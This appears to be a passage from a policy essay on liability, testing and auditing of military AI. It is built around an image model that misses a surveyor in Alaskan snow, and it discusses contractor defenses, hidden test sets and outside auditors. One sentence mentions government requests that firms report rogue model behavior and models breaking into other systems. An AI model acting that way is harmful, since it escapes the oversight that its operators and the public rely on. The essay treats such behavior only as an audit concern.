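American makers of small aircraft used to face lawsuits over planes they had built decades earlier. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which ended most product liability claims against the manufacturer once an aircraft with fewer than 20 seats was 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) uses this age limit as a natural experiment to study how people behave when they can no longer sue.

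A manufacturer's liability for a plane ends when the plane is 18 years old. By then the manufacturer can do little to change the design, so any sudden change in accidents at that age should come mostly from owners and pilots. Helland and Tabarrok sampled 20,000 aircraft from a registry of over 210,000, covering 1982 to 2003. Their statistical analysis accounted for each plane's age and model, the year, and the kind of owner.

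| Comparison | Estimated change in the chance of an accident |
|---|---|
| Planes over and under 18, before and after the 1994 law | Down 11.2% |
| Planes that turned 18 in the years after the law | Down 11.6% |
| Planes aged 19 compared with planes aged 17 | Down about 15%, but not statistically significant |
| Check using a pretend law in 1987 | No significant change |

In the first comparison, the yearly chance of an accident fell by about 0.08 percentage points from a base of 0.74 percent. Applied to the 1993 figures, that drop would mean roughly 150 fewer accidents and 58 fewer deaths a year. The check with a pretend law makes it less likely that planes become safer at age 18 for some other reason.

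Owners stopped flying about 5 percent of the aircraft that had lost coverage, and night flying, already uncommon, fell by around two-thirds. Pilots of these planes were also more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. Evidence that the average plane flew fewer hours was weak. According to Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013), Tabarrok later put the fall in accidents at 13.6 percent and attributed most of it to modest changes in how much and how people flew. Some of the safety improvement therefore came from people giving up flights.

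This supports one argument for protecting builders, that users take more care when they can't recover damages from the manufacturer. But it probably doesn't apply well to military systems. The private pilots who lost the right to sue could decide not to fly at night. A soldier can't refuse a night flight because the manufacturer has a legal defense, and a pedestrian has no control over the Army truck's brakes. The Army might be able to use its equipment more carefully, but protecting the builder from injury suits gives it little new reason to, because the Army doesn't lose any injury claim of its own.

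The history of the 1994 law also supports Justice Scalia's worry in *Boyle* that liability would discourage suppliers. Helland and Tabarrok write that Cessna and Beech had stopped making small planes because of liability and started again soon after Congress passed the law. Lawsuits against a typical manufacturer fell from as many as 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001.

The aviation study can't show whether protected builders design less safe products, because it holds the design constant. The law also leaves a manufacturer liable for a plane's first 18 years, so a company designing a new model still has a strong reason to make it safe. The contractor defense, by contrast, can protect a builder from the day of delivery.

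Neither the job-training research nor the aviation study isolates the effect of the government contractor defense. A researcher could compare how often similar equipment failed depending on whether the defense covered it. The comparison would be difficult because the defense depends on close government review, which may make equipment safer on its own. Equipment that gets such review also tends to be more complex and more dangerous to use, and the accident records may be secret. Comparing designs from before and after *Boyle* was decided in 1988 would not avoid these problems, since some lower courts already recognized a version of the defense before then.

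## What would make someone responsible for omitted conditions?

The rules adopted after the Zylon failures required vest makers to show how their vests would perform after years of wear. A buyer of AI can likewise decide in advance who must investigate untested conditions and who pays for any resulting harm if nobody does. In the Alaska example, an image model passes a test without snow and then fails to detect a surveyor in a snowy clearing. Each remedy would change what the Army or the builder did before that accident, or who paid for it afterward.

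### A promise of fitness

The builder could promise that the model is fit for a stated purpose, such as finding people on live-fire ranges in Alaska in every month of the year. This would cover snow without mentioning it, much as the promise of a twenty-year lifetime in *Højgaard* covered a faulty formula. The builder would have to compensate the Army if the model failed, and would raise its price to reflect that risk. Unlike a 95 percent threshold alone, the promise would also give the builder a reason to ask what the ranges look like in January.

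A careful company might refuse to give a guarantee, because it can't foresee every condition on a range, and the contract could then go to a careless company that signs anything. The Army could reduce that risk by asking the builder to promise only to learn how the Army will use the model and to test it in the conditions a competent engineer would expect there. That promise would cover snow in Alaska but not ash from an unexpected eruption.

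The purpose also has to be something the Army can test. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), requirements such as "detects targets as well as humans" are ambiguous, because they could mean matching the best person or the average one. A purpose that names places and months is easier to check.

A fitness promise would help the Army more than the surveyor, who isn't a party to the contract. The requirement that the helicopter fly safely in bad weather didn't help the families in the Chinook case, because the court treated it as a general goal. But a stated purpose that names Alaska would at least make it hard for the builder to argue that snow was unforeseeable.

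### A declared operating range

The builder could list the conditions in which it has tested the model instead of promising that the model is fit for use, and the contract could treat every other condition as untested. If the list didn't include snow, the Army would know it had no evidence about snow and would have to pay for a test, keep the model off snowy ranges or accept the risk. The builder would have to report any failure it learned of in unlisted conditions. The Army would have to report such failures to the builder too, because a builder often can't see how the military uses its model.

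Department of Defense guidance already contains parts of this arrangement. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI, requires test strategies to include model cards describing a model's capabilities and limitations. Test plans must account for surroundings that could push a system outside its expected limits. Testers must also support monitoring after delivery, for example with automatic alerts or a way to return to an earlier version. The manual assigns these duties to officials, so they bind a builder only if its contract includes them.

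A builder could protect itself by declaring a very narrow range, but the Army would see that before paying and could choose a competitor. Combinations of conditions are harder to deal with. A model that works in snow and at dusk may fail in snow at dusk. Ten conditions with four settings each produce more than a million combinations. The manual mentions combinatorial testing, which covers interactions between conditions systematically. There are only 720 pairs of settings, and a single test covers 45 of them, so testers can check every pair with a few dozen well-chosen tests. They could still miss a failure that needs three conditions at once.

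A declared range is compatible with an "any lawful use" clause because it records what nobody has tested without forbidding anything. It would also fit the department's AI principles better than the clause alone, since they call for "explicit, well-defined uses".

### Testing every new version

Under the manual, program managers must decide in advance what will trigger new testing after a system enters service. Testers must also keep a set of test data that they never share with the developer, including examples unlike the training data. This makes gaming the test much harder, because the developer can't tune its model to the hidden images. Those images will include snow only if someone thinks of snow or collects images from the ranges where the Army will use the model.

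To judge a developer's own results, testers also need its training data, trained parameters and methods. The manual tells them to help program managers write that access into contracts. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that developers may consider such information proprietary and suggests asking for bids with different levels of openness. The buyer can then compare the price of access with the savings on testing.

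Retesting takes time as well as money, and the Pentagon's leaders want to move faster. In January 2026 they called for deploying the latest models within 30 days of release and created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive test requirements not set by statute, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The board could presumably waive much of the manual, because it is department policy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department now treats barriers such as testing as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

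Delay can lead to deaths if the old version is worse, but repeating a test takes much less work than designing one. Suppose the old version finds 80 percent of people in snow and an update cuts that to 40 percent. With 30 hidden snow images and a pass mark of 19, the updated version would pass less than 1 percent of the time. A version that still found 80 percent would fail about 1 percent of the time. Once the Army has the images, a computer could run this check in minutes.

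The manual doesn't yet cover the models the Pentagon is most eager to update, because it excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon and intelligence officials 120 days to develop standardized methods for testing national security AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*.

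Thorough testing by the government also strengthens the builder's defense under *Boyle*, so the surveyor would be more likely to lose a suit. But testing would have given the Army a chance to keep the model off snowy ranges, so the surveyor might not have been hurt.

### Hiding a flaw in a product that passed

The False Claims Act can apply to a builder whose product passed every test, as Toyobo's settlement showed. The act punishes knowingly false claims for government money, and "knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard. A builder that doesn't look for problems therefore takes a greater risk under the act than under the warning condition in *Boyle*.

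Fina and Suzor, in *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement*, expect most cases against AI contractors to involve false statements about what a model can do. Suppose the builder in the Alaska example had privately found that its model detects 40 percent of people in snow, but told the Army that it knew of no weakness in outdoor scenes. That statement would be false even if the model passed the 1,000-image test. If the contract didn't require the builder to disclose weaknesses and the builder said nothing, the government might struggle to identify a false claim. Requiring the builder to list known failures would fill that gap, and a builder that certified the list without checking its own files could be reckless.

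The builder may have to pay up to three times the government's loss, plus penalties. The act also rewards insiders who report fraud, which makes discovery more likely. In the example of the truck with faulty brakes, keeping quiet cost the builder an expected $1 million if a court had a 20 percent chance of learning what the builder knew. If the prospect of a reward raised that chance to 60 percent, the expected cost would rise to $3 million, even without the act's own penalties.

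Proving that a false statement mattered is harder. Fina and Suzor cite the Supreme Court's decision in *Escobar*, which requires a misstatement to be material to the government's decision to pay. Agencies buy AI knowing that it makes mistakes. If officials knew about a weakness and paid anyway, the builder can argue that the truth would not have changed their decision. Its lawyers could also quote Hegseth's view that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment".

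That argument shouldn't excuse every concealed flaw. An army that accepts a 5 percent average error rate hasn't agreed to a model that misses 60 percent of people in snow. Officials could make this clearer by stating in the contract which results would make them reject the model.

A builder may also say that it didn't know about the flaw. Fina and Suzor note that even developers often can't explain a model's output, and that the version at issue may no longer exist by the time of a lawsuit. The government can easily prevent the loss of old versions by keeping a copy of each one it approves. The difficulty of explaining outputs matters less if the builder's files contain the bad test result, because a builder can know that a model fails in snow without knowing why.

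The surveyor would get none of the money, which goes to the government and the whistleblower. A fraud case can still bring out evidence that injured people use later. The injury suits over the Combat Arms earplug followed a fraud case.

### Testers outside the program

POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* explains that operational testing assesses whether a weapon will be useful in combat, not just whether it meets its technical requirements. Congress created the Pentagon's office of operational test and evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after scandals that included the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam. The office's director reports to both the defense secretary and Congress, so the officials who run a program can't simply overrule a bad result.

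On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), said an internal review had found redundant and nonessential work that slowed weapons delivery. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorized civilian positions before the order, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026, though a letter from lawmakers, also citing GAO, gives 126 for the first figure. The office oversaw 265 programs in 2024 and 173 in 2025.

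According to GAO, the reorganization streamlined some processes, but staff had to take on programs in fields they didn't know. Staff said the military was now more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". They also worried that the armed forces could avoid some tests by using a faster acquisition route called the middle tier. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on that route, according to the lawmakers' letter, published by Senator Warren's office (2026).

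The office is still operating, but less publicly. The August 12 letter includes a complaint that the Pentagon had removed all the office's unclassified annual reports from its website by July 31. One of those reports contained the warning about the P-8A's requirements. Congress has since required the defense secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job, and in June the office was still studying how many people it needs.

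Hegseth claimed in his memorandum that the cuts to independent testing would save more than $300 million a year. At that rate, it would take six years to save what the Army has spent on its IVAS headset program. The comparison is imperfect because testers rely on others to act on the problems they find, and the Army bought those headsets despite poor results in trials.

Builders also have reason to want capable testers, because an overworked evaluator with no background in machine learning would make a poor witness for a company that relies on *Boyle*. Cutting the office could therefore weaken builders' legal defenses as well as leave soldiers with worse equipment.

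### Outside auditors

AI companies may soon have another source of evidence. On September 29, 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that calls for internal safety controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord creates no regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*), but they haven't agreed on a date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

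An audit could help show what a builder knew. If an auditor reports a dangerous weakness, the builder can hardly claim later that it didn't know. It would then have to warn its military customer in order to keep the protection of *Boyle*. It also matters that the auditors report to directors under the accord, because a director's bad faith, unlike an engineer's, can remove a builder's protection from liability for damaged government property.

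These audits probably wouldn't have found the problem with snow. The accord concentrates on severe dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons and models that break into other systems. The government's AI task force had a similar focus in October, when it told companies to report rogue behavior by their models (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). An image detector's failure to spot people in winter is ordinary by comparison. The Pentagon would have to extend the audit by contract to cover the model it is buying and the places where it plans to use that model.

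The companies pay for the audits, and a company that fears lawsuits may choose a narrow scope or have its lawyers commission the work to keep the report confidential. Confidentiality can protect a lawyer's advice, but it generally doesn't protect the underlying facts, such as the results of a test the company ran. A narrow scope is harder to overcome, but the government could require the auditor to list what it did not examine, so that officials would at least know where to look.

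### What Congress could change

The Congressional Research Service has listed several ways Congress could respond to *Hencely*, the decision that let an injured soldier sue the contractor Fluor. These options would affect a suit like his as follows.

| Option | Effect on a suit like Hencely's | Who would bear the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | It can go ahead if the contractor broke its instructions | The contractor, if it loses |
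| Block suits over combat activities, even if the contractor broke its contract | It ends | The injured person, apart from any benefits |
| Write the Court's limit into law | As now, but later courts could not change it | The contractor, if it loses |
| Bar contractors from using the combat exception | It can go ahead, and contractors that obeyed orders would need another defense | The contractor, unless another defense succeeds |

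Congress has previously blocked suits against contractors over atomic weapons testing. A similar law for combat would lower prices and keep juries away from military decisions, but it would also protect a company that ignored the military's orders. Limiting the law to contractors that followed specific instructions would preserve most of the benefit without protecting those that disobeyed.

None of these options would help the surveyor much, because a training range in Alaska isn't a battlefield. To address omitted conditions, Congress would have to change the rule in *Boyle*. It could, for example, require builders to disclose dangers that reasonable testing would have revealed, as well as those they knew about. The builder in the truck example would then have reason to pay for the brake study that it skips under the present rule.

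Justice Scalia didn't want builders to be at risk for missing a defect, and a jury that knows about an accident may think any test the builder left out was an obvious one to run. The statute could limit that risk by protecting a builder that ran the tests officials had approved and handed over every result. The builder would still have a reason to propose a snow test, since officials could hardly approve a plan for Alaska without one.

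Contractors would rather have an indemnity. Defense lawyer S. Vance Wittie told Bloomberg Law that after *Hencely* a contractor will need to show "a close link between the challenged conduct and a specific federal policy". A contractor can't easily show that for a condition nobody considered. Agencies can already promise indemnity for unusual hazards under Public Law 85-804, and Congress could make such promises more common.

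With an indemnity, taxpayers would pay the victim. If the money came from the program's own budget, the Army would become more careful. In the truck example, it would have a financial reason to buy the fix for the brakes. The usual worry is that the builder would become careless. To keep the builder honest, the indemnity could exclude any danger that the builder knew about and hid.

### Payment without proof of fault

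Every remedy discussed so far requires someone to prove what a contract said, what a company knew or what officials reviewed. A compensation fund could pay people for their injuries without such proof. Crootof has long argued for a similar way to compensate civilians harmed by accidents in war and to hold militaries more accountable for those accidents.

The government would bear the cost, which Crootof expects would give it more reason to learn from its mistakes. She cites experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents and traced half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan to misidentification. They also found that special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. This suggests that protecting civilians need not weaken a military, though it doesn't prove that greater care caused the success. Hegseth has since closed the Pentagon offices that worked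 on reducing civilian harm, so few people may be left to act on what claims to a fund revealed.

A no-fault fund would avoid compensating only the victims of negligence, which troubled the court in *Koohi* as unfair, but it would still have to limit who qualifies, perhaps to civilians whom a military attacked by mistake. It might also let a military excuse bad decisions for little money. If payments were small and came from a general account, no commander or program manager would notice them. Crootof herself says such a scheme would not prevent war crimes or eliminate accidents.

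Congress could create a similar fund for accidents at home, much as federal workers receive fixed compensation for injuries on the job. The fund would pay the surveyor in Alaska without requiring proof that anyone should have thought of snow. It could then investigate the accident and recover the money from the builder if the builder had hidden a bad test result, or from the Army's program if officials had seen the result and used the model anyway.
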